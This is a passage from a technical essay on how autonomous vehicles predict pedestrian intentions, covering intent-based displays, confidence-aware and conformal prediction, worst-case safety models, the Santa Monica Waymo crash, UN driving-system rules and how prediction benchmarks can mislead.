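There is some evidence that robotaxis do not always give way where they should. In 2024, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler repeatedly tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and reported that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him. His experience at one crossing can't establish how often this happens across the fleet, but it is enough to contradict the premise of the exploitation argument that the cars stop for everyone.

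In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo's cars had become noticeably more assertive in San Francisco traffic. Waymo replied that it had deliberately made them more confident because it needed to do so to operate at scale in such a busy city. This argument is reasonable for merging or taking a turn at a four-way stop, where excessive hesitation confuses other drivers, but it is much weaker at a crosswalk, where the pedestrian has priority and the car goes ahead on a guess that she won't use it.

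At a crosswalk, the car should probably yield without trying to estimate how determined the pedestrian is. Elsewhere, it can probably go first, provided that it approaches slowly enough to stop if she walks. In the crossing game, a lower speed reduces the harm if both go, so the car can tolerate more uncertainty about how determined she is. This policy slows the car on every street with people at the kerb, but it doesn't depend on intimidating pedestrians.

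### Signalling back to pedestrians

Some of these stand-offs happen because the pedestrian can't tell what the car will do. There may be no driver to wave her across, so engineers have proposed external displays that use words, symbols or lights. A common design shows its message whenever someone is within a fixed distance. Sun and colleagues instead built a display that lights up only when the car and the pedestrian seem to have incompatible intentions.

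Their system starts by calculating how much the pedestrian would have to change speed to reach the point where their paths cross at the same time as the car:

required acceleration = 2 × (her distance − her speed × the car's arrival time) / (the car's arrival time)²

Suppose she is 3 metres from that point and walking at 1.2 metres per second. If the car will arrive in 4 seconds, the result is about −0.23 m/s². She would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the car, which suggests she will cross first. If the car will arrive in 2 seconds, the result is +0.3 m/s², which suggests she will let it pass. The system makes the same calculation from the pedestrian's side to judge the car's intention.

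Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 275 encounters that drones recorded at German intersections, rather than putting the dividing line at zero. They report that it correctly identified who would go first about 95% of the time. Each encounter supplied many data points, so this figure may be too high if points from the same encounter appeared in both training and testing.

The system then combines the two estimates into a cooperation score. Each side gets a number between 0 and 1, and the score is high when one is near 1 and the other near 0:

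score = *a* × (1 − *b*) + *b* × (1 − *a*)

The display stays off if the two sides agree about who goes first and the score is at least 0.9. It comes on if both want to yield or both want to go, and the score is below 0.9. The score requirement in the second rule has no effect, because when the two sides conflict, both numbers are on the same side of 0.5 and the score can't exceed 0.5. The published rules also don't cover cases where the two sides agree but the score is below 0.9, such as values of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a score of 0.82.

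To test the display, 32 people in virtual-reality headsets tried to cross a two-lane road as quickly as they could without being hit. An automated car approached at 7 metres per second (about 16 mph) in one lane, and a human-driven car approached at the same speed in the other. Each participant faced an automated car that yielded and one that did not, with three types of display: none, one that came on within 25 metres, and the intent-based one. The message was "WALK" or "DON'T WALK". These are the averages when the car yielded:

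| Measure | No display | Fixed-distance display | Intent-based display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first look to crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Whole interaction | 10.1 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| How safe they felt, out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

Most of the improvement in how quickly people set off came from having a display at all. The intent-based version saved a further 0.65 seconds, but this is small compared with the variation between people and would not be statistically significant in a simple test on the published averages. The intent-based display also came on in every trial with a yielding car, so its advantage here could only have come from the message's timing.

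In Sun and colleagues' tables, when the car yielded, the fixed-distance display made the interaction 12.8% shorter than no display did. The intent-based display made it 13.0% shorter than the fixed-distance display did, and 24% shorter than no display. Their conclusion wrongly reports the first two figures as the intent-based display's efficiency gains, 12.8% when the car yielded and 13.0% when it did not.

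When the car did not yield, the intent-based display came on in 17 of 32 trials. It stayed off in the other 15 because the system estimated that the pedestrian's intent did not conflict with the car's. Participants stopped to let the car pass an average of 2.2 seconds after their first look, compared with about 3 seconds in the other two conditions.

The safety results are less clear. Sun and colleagues measured the gap between the times when the pedestrian and each vehicle would reach the point where their paths crossed, so a larger gap is safer. For the human-driven car in the other lane, the middle half of the gaps ran from 2 to 5 seconds without a display, 1.4 to 3.8 seconds with the fixed-distance display, and 1.7 to 4.5 seconds with the intent-based one. The intent-based display seems to have distracted people less than the fixed-distance one, but they still left a smaller gap with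 the other car than they did with no display.

This matters most for "WALK", which a pedestrian could easily take to mean that the whole road is clear, when the message can guarantee only that the automated car will stop. A message about the car's own action, such as "STOPPING", would be narrower, though the study didn't test one. The car can also brake early and smoothly, which pedestrians can see without reading anything. In the yielding trials, it began braking only 15 metres away, so braking sooner might have removed some of the hesitation that the displays reduced.

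## Staying safe when the inference is wrong

A car can brake early and signal clearly but still be wrong about what the person ahead intends. Her real goal may be missing from the system's list of possible goals, the network may have had no similar recordings to learn from, or she may change her mind. Engineers partly address this by having the system check its forecasts as it drives and leave more room when they are wrong. They also set limits on the car's speed and distance that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

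### Noticing that a forecast has failed

If a person keeps making moves the model rated unlikely, the model is probably wrong about her. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot planner built on this idea. The planner uses the noisy-rational model, in which β sets how strongly a detour counts against a goal. But it treats β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, rather than how rational she is. If a woman walks around a coffee spill the robot hasn't detected, the model will rate her path as irrational, although it is sensible.

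The system gives a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every movement. For a simple example with only two values, suppose the model considers one goal, the far end of the pavement, and a woman can take her next 2-metre step ahead, towards the road, away from it, or back. These steps add 0, 2, 2 and 4 metres to her route, respectively. At β = 2 per metre, the model gives going straight on a probability close to 1. At β = 0.05, it gives the four directions nearly equal probabilities.

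- P(step towards the road, if β = 2) = e⁻⁴ / (1 + 2e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.018
- P(step towards the road, if β = 0.05) = e^(−0.1) / (1 + 2e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.249

The pedestrian has been walking straight, so the system starts with a probability of 0.9 for β = 2. Then she turns towards the road. After one step, the probability of β = 2 falls to 0.9 × 0.018 / (0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.249), or about 0.39.

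| | Probability that β = 2 | Predicted chance that her next step is towards the road |
|---|---|---|
| Before she turns | 0.90 | 4% |
| After one step | 0.39 | 16% |
| After two steps | 0.04 | 24% |

With β fixed at 2, the last column would stay at 1.8% however many steps she took towards the road. The updated forecast is much more cautious, but it becomes so by spreading probability more evenly across the directions, so the last column can't rise above 25%, an equal chance for each direction. In the earlier example, where crossing was on the list of goals, the same two steps raised the probability that she was crossing from 0.1 to 0.86. Estimating β therefore gives some protection when a goal is missing from the list, but it is still worth including the goal.

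After a long stretch of predictable walking, the system can be slow to lower β, just as it was slow to change its estimate of the goal in the earlier example. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities back towards equal between observations, so that older evidence counts for less.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in a motion-capture room, then simulated a quadcopter flying through the same space as each recording played. They compared the version that updated β with two that kept it fixed, at 10 (very confident) and 0.05 (barely confident). When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew, all three performed similarly. When people had to avoid the spill, the updating version generally kept further from them than either fixed version did, and it reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the list, all three kept similar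 distances, but the updating version finished several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, the version with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the updating one. The planner's threshold may be part of the reason. The planner rejects any position for the robot where the chance of a collision is above 1%. A forecast spread evenly over 200 separate positions gives each of them 0.5%, so the planner could accept all of them. Designers who widen a system's forecasts without also checking how its threshold behaves may lose some of the extra caution.

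Fisac and colleagues also claim that the planned paths are collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, which is stronger than their calculation supports. To save computing time, the program uses the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. For a path with five moments, each with an independent 1% risk, it would report 1% instead of the true total of 4.9%. Risks at neighbouring moments usually overlap, which makes the error smaller, and the robot keeps replanning. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic.

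The simulated quadcopter flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the walkers' speed, and the recorded people could not react to it. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed the method further in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* and demonstrated it with a small quadcopter flying near a pedestrian. These are reasonable tests of the idea, but a car has much less time to change its plan.

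*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) gives an example closer to driving. A self-driving car is crossing a junction at 21 metres per second (47 mph) with right of way when another driver sets off early from a stop sign. The cars around that driver stay still, so a forecasting network that uses the movement of neighbouring vehicles predicts that this one will too. When the driver moves, the system lowers its confidence estimate for the network and allows for a wider range of movements. It detects a possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line. Without the confidence estimate, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. Hard braking from that speed takes about 32 metres, so the car can stop in time only with the earlier warning.

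*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work by using hardware to speed up the inference. Even with faster computation, the system must observe a surprising movement before it can detect that its prediction is wrong. If it predicts that a woman waiting at the kerb will stay there, her behaviour matches that prediction until she steps off. When a child is hidden behind a van, the system has no observed movement to compare with its prediction.

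### Setting margins from past misses

Conformal prediction sets the margin around a forecast in advance, based on how far off similar forecasts have been. It works with any forecaster, including a network that nobody can interpret. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) cites work that uses conformal prediction to plan around moving obstacles.

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 99 pedestrians that the network did not train on. For each one, the engineer measures the distance between the position that the network predicted two seconds ahead and the person's actual position, then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The margin for 95% coverage is the error at this rank:

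rank = (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95

If the 95th smallest error is 1.1 metres, the car treats everything within 1.1 metres of the predicted position as possibly occupied. If the next pedestrian comes from the same mix of people and situations as the 99 recorded pedestrians, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 100, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no more than 1.1 metres. This is true even if the network predicts poorly, though the margin may then be too wide to be useful. Covering rarer failures takes more data, and 99.9% coverage would need at least 999 recordings.

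The guarantee no longer holds when the next pedestrian doesn't come from the same mix as the recorded ones. Recordings from weekday afternoons may not be a good guide to morning school drop-off. The car can also change the mix by driving differently. If engineers recorded pedestrians around a car that gave them plenty of room, then used the resulting margin to drive closer, people might react in ways that the recordings don't include.

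Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over everyone. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 people at kerbs stepped out. A margin that covered the 980 who stayed and missed all 20 who stepped out would have 98% coverage, above the 95% target. Engineers can calculate separate margins for groups that the car can recognise, such as people within a metre of the kerb, but not for people who are about to step out, because the car would have to recognise those people first.

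Another common mistake is to apply a margin meant for a single moment to a whole path. With a 95% margin at each of five moments, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 25%. The engineer can avoid this by ranking the largest errors from each recorded path, one per path.

### Limits that need no goal

A reachable set contains every position that someone could occupy at a given moment, based on where they are now and how fast they can move. If a pedestrian can run at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, her reachable set after one second is a circle with a radius of 3 metres, and after two seconds the radius is 6 metres. The car can carry on as long as it could still stop without entering any part of the road that she could have reached by then. This method doesn't use a list of possible goals, so it avoids errors caused by engineers leaving a goal off the list.

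In Tempe, the method would have flagged Elaine Herzberg almost as soon as the radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was then about 7 metres from the SUV's lane, based on the rough positions worked out earlier, and a person walking at 2 metres per second would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds. The software could therefore have identified a possible collision without classifying her correctly, tracking her past movement or inferring her goal. But it would also have flagged someone standing on the median with no intention of crossing.

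Engineers can make the sets smaller by assuming that people obey some traffic rules. *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance* (2024) cites work on sets that account for both traffic rules and occlusion. The assumption is useful for predicting drivers, who mostly stay on their own side of the road. But leaving illegal crossings out of the sets for pedestrians would repeat Uber's mistake in a different form.

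Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns worst-case reasoning into rules for driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced it, starts with the gap that a car should keep behind another. RSS assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates as hard as it can during that time, and then brakes only moderately:

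safe gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the minimum braking it will apply, and b_max is the hardest braking the front car could apply. (*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the same formula but mistakenly describes *a* as the front car's acceleration.) Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

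- While it responds, the rear car travels 11.2 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² ≈ 5.9 metres and speeds up to 12.2 m/s.
- It then needs 12.2² / (2 × 4) ≈ 18.6 metres to stop.
- The front car travels 11.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 7.8 metres before it stops.

The safe gap is therefore about 16.6 metres, or 1.5 seconds of driving. The formula doesn't use an estimate of what the front driver intends, but the result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 8.6 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to RSS, including the rules for cars driving towards each other. Such a proof can establish that the gap is sufficient under the assumed limits, but not that those limits are right for a wet road.

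Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to keep the car from causing a collision, which is a weaker goal than avoiding all collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that RSS prevents all collisions only if everyone on the road follows its rules. This is a sensible way to share responsibility between drivers, who are trained and licensed, but it is much less satisfactory for a child, who may not know the rules and will suffer most of the harm if she breaks them.

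### Who decides what is foreseeable

All these limits depend on how fast, how suddenly and in which directions engineers assume people can move. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. According to the working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard doesn't cover prediction or perception errors and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The standard would therefore not cover the changing labels that erased Herzberg's tracking history in Tempe.

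Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard by expressing each assumption as a bound on movement and taking the numbers from recorded data. That is better than guessing, but someone still has to decide how much of the data to cover. If a bound on speed leaves out the fastest 1% of pedestrians, many of those left out will be running, perhaps into the road. IEEE has since published guidance on choosing and checking these values, IEEE 3321-2024, and has prepared an amendment with more scenarios and types of road user.

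The companies that build the cars play a large part in writing the standard. In mid-2022, the working group's acting chair came from Waymo and its secretary from Uber, according to an IEEE status update (2022). Both officers know more than most people about how road users behave around self-driving cars. But their companies also benefit if the assumptions allow the cars to drive faster, so regulators should be able to inspect the numbers each company chooses. The update also lists driving with limited visibility among the proposals for future work.

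IEEE's public summary doesn't establish whether a pedestrian crossing midblock is reasonably foreseeable. In Tempe, where Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, it clearly was. Even if pedestrians crossed midblock on only 1 in 10,000 trips, Uber's fleet would have encountered about five such crossings in its 50,000 trips along that route.

A self-driving car should prepare for people to cross midblock where there are obvious signs that they might, such as a worn path across a median, a bus stop opposite a shop or a line of parents' cars outside a school. People could step out almost anywhere, and a car that prepared for it everywhere would be very slow, which is a fair objection to using a single rule for all streets.

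### A child behind a queue in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives only preliminary facts. The car had dropped off a passenger, turned left at a stop sign and was heading north on 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the southbound lane for the junction the Waymo had just left. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went towards its front, then crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban.

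The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

If the car had seen the girl, it could have guessed her goal fairly easily, since she was outside a school at drop-off time. But the queue blocked its view until she was crossing. Neither goal inference nor a crossing-intention model can work on someone the car hasn't detected, so safety depended on how fast the car approached the gap.

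The published accounts differ on what the vehicles were doing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB describes a queue and says she got out of the vehicle behind the SUV. Its account is probably more reliable, because it came out five weeks later and draws on video from the school and the car. This difference affects what the car could have anticipated. A child can get out of any vehicle in a drop-off queue, so one could appear from any gap in it.

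Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no speed at impact. Waymo also claims that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not release an analysis of this crash, according to a press report that Boing Boing quotes.

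A simple calculation helps to judge that claim. Suppose a child appears 5 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s² after a short delay. The highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time satisfies:

v × delay + v² / (2 × 7) = 5

| Delay before hard braking | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time | Speed at impact if it approaches at 17 mph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 mph | Stops in time |
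| 0.2 seconds | 15.8 mph | 7 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 12.5 mph | 14 mph |
| 1 second | 8.7 mph | 17 mph |

Waymo's two figures are close to the middle rows, so they are plausible if the girl appeared about 5 metres ahead and the car responded about 0.3 seconds sooner than a human would. The published accounts don't give that distance, and other combinations of distance and response time would also fit. If 5 metres is about right, Waymo was comparing its car with a very alert driver, because someone who took a full second to respond would have hit her without slowing.

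But Waymo's comparison begins when the girl appears, with the human driver also travelling at 17 mph, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past a drop-off queue. At 12 mph, the driver in the table with a half-second delay would have stopped in time. At 15 mph with a 0.2-second delay, the car itself would have stopped about half a metre short of her.

NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" during this earlier part of the drive, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what it did after the impact.

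The published facts don't establish whether the car broke the speed limit moments before the crash, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that it probably did. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph one. The car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. If it left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph about 5 metres before the impact, it accelerated at only about 0.9 m/s², which is gentle. The car's speed log should settle the question.

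The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, is mainly about other incidents. It mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gives no findings from it.

### Why the worst case can't always rule

Engineers often object that a car that allowed for everything could not drive at all. The objection is correct if the car allows for every physically possible movement. Suppose a car 2 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The gap between them is 0.75 metres. At speed *v*, there is a final stretch of road in which the car is too close to stop before reaching her, and it takes v / 14 seconds to drive through it. If she can run at 3 metres per second, she must not be able to cover the gap in that time:

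3 × v / 14 ≤ 0.75, so v ≤ 3.5 m/s

The car would have to pass everyone at the kerb at 8 mph or less. If the engineer instead assumes that pedestrians walk briskly, at 1.5 metres per second, the limit rises to 16 mph. Oncoming traffic is harder still, because a driver could swerve across the centre line at the last moment and hit the car even if it had stopped. A strict worst-case planner would therefore never enter a two-way street, which is an extreme case of the frozen-robot problem.

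Practical designs have to combine worst-case limits with some judgement about what is likely. Fisac and colleagues use a worst-case bound for the robot's deviation from its planned path, which engineers can calculate from its mechanics and the expected disturbances. They use probabilities for the person's movements. This makes sense because the designers know far more about the robot than about the people around it.

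Another approach adjusts the size of the reachable set according to the system's confidence, as in the stop-sign example. The car allows for the movements the model predicts are likely while its forecasts are accurate, and for more of what is physically possible when they fail. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies a similar method to recorded highway traffic and simulated vehicles cutting in.

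This would not have helped in Santa Monica, where the car had no earlier forecast of the girl to check. To handle occlusion, the planner can treat each blocked area as if someone were hidden at its edge and limit the car's speed according to how far ahead it could detect them. With 5 metres of warning and a 0.2-second delay, the limit is about 16 mph. The added travel time depends on how widely the car applies this rule. Driving at 16 mph instead of 25 mph on every street with parked vehicles would add about 50 seconds per kilometre, while slowing from 17 to 15 mph along a 30-metre school queue adds only half a second.

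There is therefore a strong case for assuming the worst where a hidden person is reasonably likely and making more ordinary assumptions elsewhere. The car still has to recognise such places, and that inference can also be wrong. But it can identify a school at drop-off time from a map and a clock, which are much more dependable than a guess about an unseen child. It can also slow down for a queue of stationary vehicles without knowing that a school is nearby.

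Emergency braking should remain available for whatever the earlier layers miss. Uber's decision to suppress braking for a second in Tempe weakened this last protection in the situations where the forecast had already failed. In Santa Monica, hard braking did not prevent the collision, but it probably made the girl's injuries less severe.

### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (ADS). According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, record data from each vehicle, and continuously monitor and report on vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical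 Regulation* (2026) adds that they must test the system virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

The rules don't specify which goals to assign to pedestrians or how wide a margin to use. GlobalAutoRegs, reporting on an earlier session, notes that the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, describes the duty to prevent harm as covering what is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A manufacturer will therefore have to justify its own answer to the question IEEE 2846 leaves partly open. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two companies could make different assumptions about the same street and both win approval.

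The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements with different legal effects. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while AFP quotes a UN official who expected January 2027. AFP's date is probably safer for a manufacturer to plan around because it comes from a named official.

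The European Union supported the UN rules and has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The EU rules already involve an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting from vehicles in service, so the UN approach will be familiar to European regulators.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government doesn't approve an ADS before it goes on the road. The vote in June doesn't change that by itself. At a UN session in January, the US representative said the government intended to publish the draft for public comment. For now, NHTSA relies mainly on mandatory crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, and states add their own traffic laws and permits. In the Santa Monica investigation, which is typical, Waymo had to report the crash, but the regulator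 is deciding what counted as appropriate caution only after the car hit a child.

The comparison with a competent human driver will have the same problem as Waymo's 14-mph claim, because a car can respond faster than any person once a child appears and still have approached too fast. UN experts were due to review draft guidance on interpreting the rules in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That guidance should state that the comparison includes how the driver would have approached the queue.

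## Testing predictions before relying on them

The UN rules require manufacturers to test an automated driving system virtually, on tracks and on real roads, but let them decide what those tests should establish about its predictions. Developers usually start with recorded data, then move to closed-loop simulation, test tracks, public roads with a safety driver, and finally driverless service. None of these tests directly measures what a pedestrian is trying to do.

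| Test | What it can show about inferred objectives | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether forecasts match what people did near the recording car | What they would have done near a car that drove differently |
| Closed-loop simulation | How the car drives when its inference is wrong | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
| Track tests | Whether real sensors and brakes cope with a chosen movement | What anyone wants, since a dummy wants nothing |
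| Supervised driving | How well forecasts fit people with real objectives | What would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over |
| Driverless service | How often the whole system hurts people | Whether good forecasts or quick braking prevented the other crashes |

Track tests are good for checking a known failure, as when Thatcham Research recreated the Tempe crash with a dummy and a bicycle. But engineers choose the dummy's path, so they will test a midblock crossing only if they have already thought of it. In supervised driving, the car encounters people doing things the engineers did not anticipate. If the safety driver brakes for one of them, engineers can rerun the scene in simulation without the driver's intervention, but they have to guess how the pedestrian would have reacted to a car that kept going.

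### How a low error can hide a missed crossing

The usual score on recorded data is displacement error, and a predictor can score well on it while missing every crossing. In an invented example, 100 people are standing at kerbs. Over the next four seconds, 98 of them stay there and 2 walk into the road at 1.5 metres per second. Predictor A forecasts that all 100 will stay. Predictor B forecasts both crossings, but wrongly has everyone drifting along the kerb at 3 centimetres per second. At the end of the four seconds, both predictors have an average error of 12 centimetres.

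| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Error for each person who stays, after 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | 0 | 3, 6, 9 and 12 cm |
| Error for each person who crosses | 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 m | 3, 6, 9 and 12 cm |
| Average error over all 100 people | 7.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Average final error | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Crossings missed | 2 of 2 | None |

If B's drift were 4 centimetres per second, B would rank below A, even though only A's mistakes could lead a car to hit someone. The miss rate would distinguish them, at 2% for A and zero for B.

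*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that the top two entries on Waymo's public forecasting benchmark were 0.01 metres apart in minADE, a measure of average forecast error. A centimetre makes no difference to a planner if it is spread evenly across all road users, but it could also come from a few large errors, and the average doesn't show which. The survey adds that researchers have done little to test models on datasets they weren't trained on, or to check how well forecasts hold up when detection or tracking fails, as it did in Tempe.

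For people who are standing still, Predictor A makes the same forecasts as a constant-velocity model. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared this simple model with neural networks, using recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes on university campuses and in pedestrian zones. The networks received 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds, while the constant-velocity model used only the last two positions.

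| Model | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED, the best network making a single prediction | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| Constant velocity with random changes of direction, best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN, a network, best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |

The averages depend heavily on one scene, Hotel. Most people there walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other four scenes, and networks that had learned that direction did badly. Without Hotel, the two best-of-20 methods would both have an average error of about 0.30 metres. Training a simple network on relative movements and randomly rotating the training paths reduced its average error from 0.74 to 0.42 metres, which was still no better than constant velocity.

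The networks' error did not increase when they were given only the latest step instead of the whole history, and knowing the true future positions of a pedestrian's neighbours did not improve their forecasts. Schöller and colleagues conclude that a long history is irrelevant and that interactions between pedestrians are too complex to predict. These conclusions may be right for people walking across a campus, but the results are weak evidence about someone deciding whether to step in front of a car. In one of their examples, the worst forecast was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned.

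Constant-velocity models do much worse when tested on where people end up. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) measured how much of the time a model's forecast included the place a person finally reached. The figure was 39% for constant velocity and 95% for a model that had learned common routes and the points where people switch between them. The second model probably had an advantage because it could predict several places at once.

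Schöller and colleagues recommend constant velocity as a standard baseline. Reporting the comparison separately for people who started, stopped or turned would be even more informative, because the baseline gets their movements wrong.

### Scoring the plan instead of the path

Engineers can also weight each forecast error by its effect on the car's plan. They run the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the paths people actually took, and measure the difference between the two plans. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph and needs to stop for each of the two people who cross. With A's forecast, it plans to travel 22 metres in the next two seconds, when it should stop within 9 metres. That 13-metre difference occurs for two of the 100 people, so A's average score is 26 centimetres. B's small drift along the kerb doesn't change the plan, so B's score is zero.

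*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) names two published measures that take planning into account, PKL and CAPO. Their usefulness depends on the quality of the planner. A planner that ignored pedestrians would make the same plan whatever the forecast, so every predictor would get a perfect score.

They also don't solve what the paper calls the dynamics gap, which it describes as the more urgent problem. A replay always continues as recorded, but on the road a forecast changes how the car moves, which changes what other people do. If the system predicts that a woman will stay at the kerb, the car keeps its speed and she may hesitate, so the system has to make its next forecast in a situation that isn't in the recording.

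Replay can therefore penalize serious errors very lightly. *PLOP* (2020), a paper on predicting trajectories, points out that a model that ignored traffic lights entirely would score worse only in the few frames where it should have anticipated braking. Once the recorded car is slowing, a model can score well by assuming it will keep slowing. In a closed-loop test, the same model would drive through the red light.

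*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway roadworks, tested two end-to-end planners in the CARLA simulator. Their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Replaying a recorded drive can't reveal this trade-off because the recording fixes the car's progress. The closed-loop test used only synthetic scenes because the vehicles in real recordings can't react.

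A single driving score can hide a trade-off around pedestrians, because a planner may make fewer needless stops by failing more often to predict that someone will cross. It is better to report needless stops and missed crossings separately, along with the speed of any impact.

### Pedestrians who share the predictor's assumptions

In a closed-loop test, someone has to write or train the rules that simulated pedestrians follow. If those rules match the predictor's assumptions, the test will be too easy. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), for example, describes a robot planner that extends the current velocity of people on straight paths and the current arc of people walking in circles. In a simulator where everyone walked in straight lines or circles, its forecasts would be nearly perfect. That result would not show how well the planner handles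 someone who stops to answer a phone.

The overlap is harder to spot when it involves goals. If simulated pedestrians choose from three goals and follow the noisy-rational model with β = 1, a predictor that uses the same goals, priors and β will give accurate probabilities because its assumptions match the simulation's. Uber's software could have passed a test in which simulated pedestrians crossed only at crosswalks.

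It helps if a separate team builds the simulated pedestrians and includes some who break the predictor's assumptions. They might head for a goal that isn't on the predictor's list, turn back halfway across or fail to notice the car. Pedestrians with explicit limits on perception, like those in the 2026 reinforcement-learning work, would be useful for this. If the car hits nobody when pedestrians behave as the predictor assumes but hits 1 in 200 when they don't, the first result mostly measured how closely the simulation matched the predictor.

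### Does 10% mean one time in ten?

If a planner brakes when the predicted probability that someone will cross exceeds a set threshold, that probability needs to be accurate. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, engineers take cases they did not use for training, group them by predicted probability, and count how many people in each group crossed.

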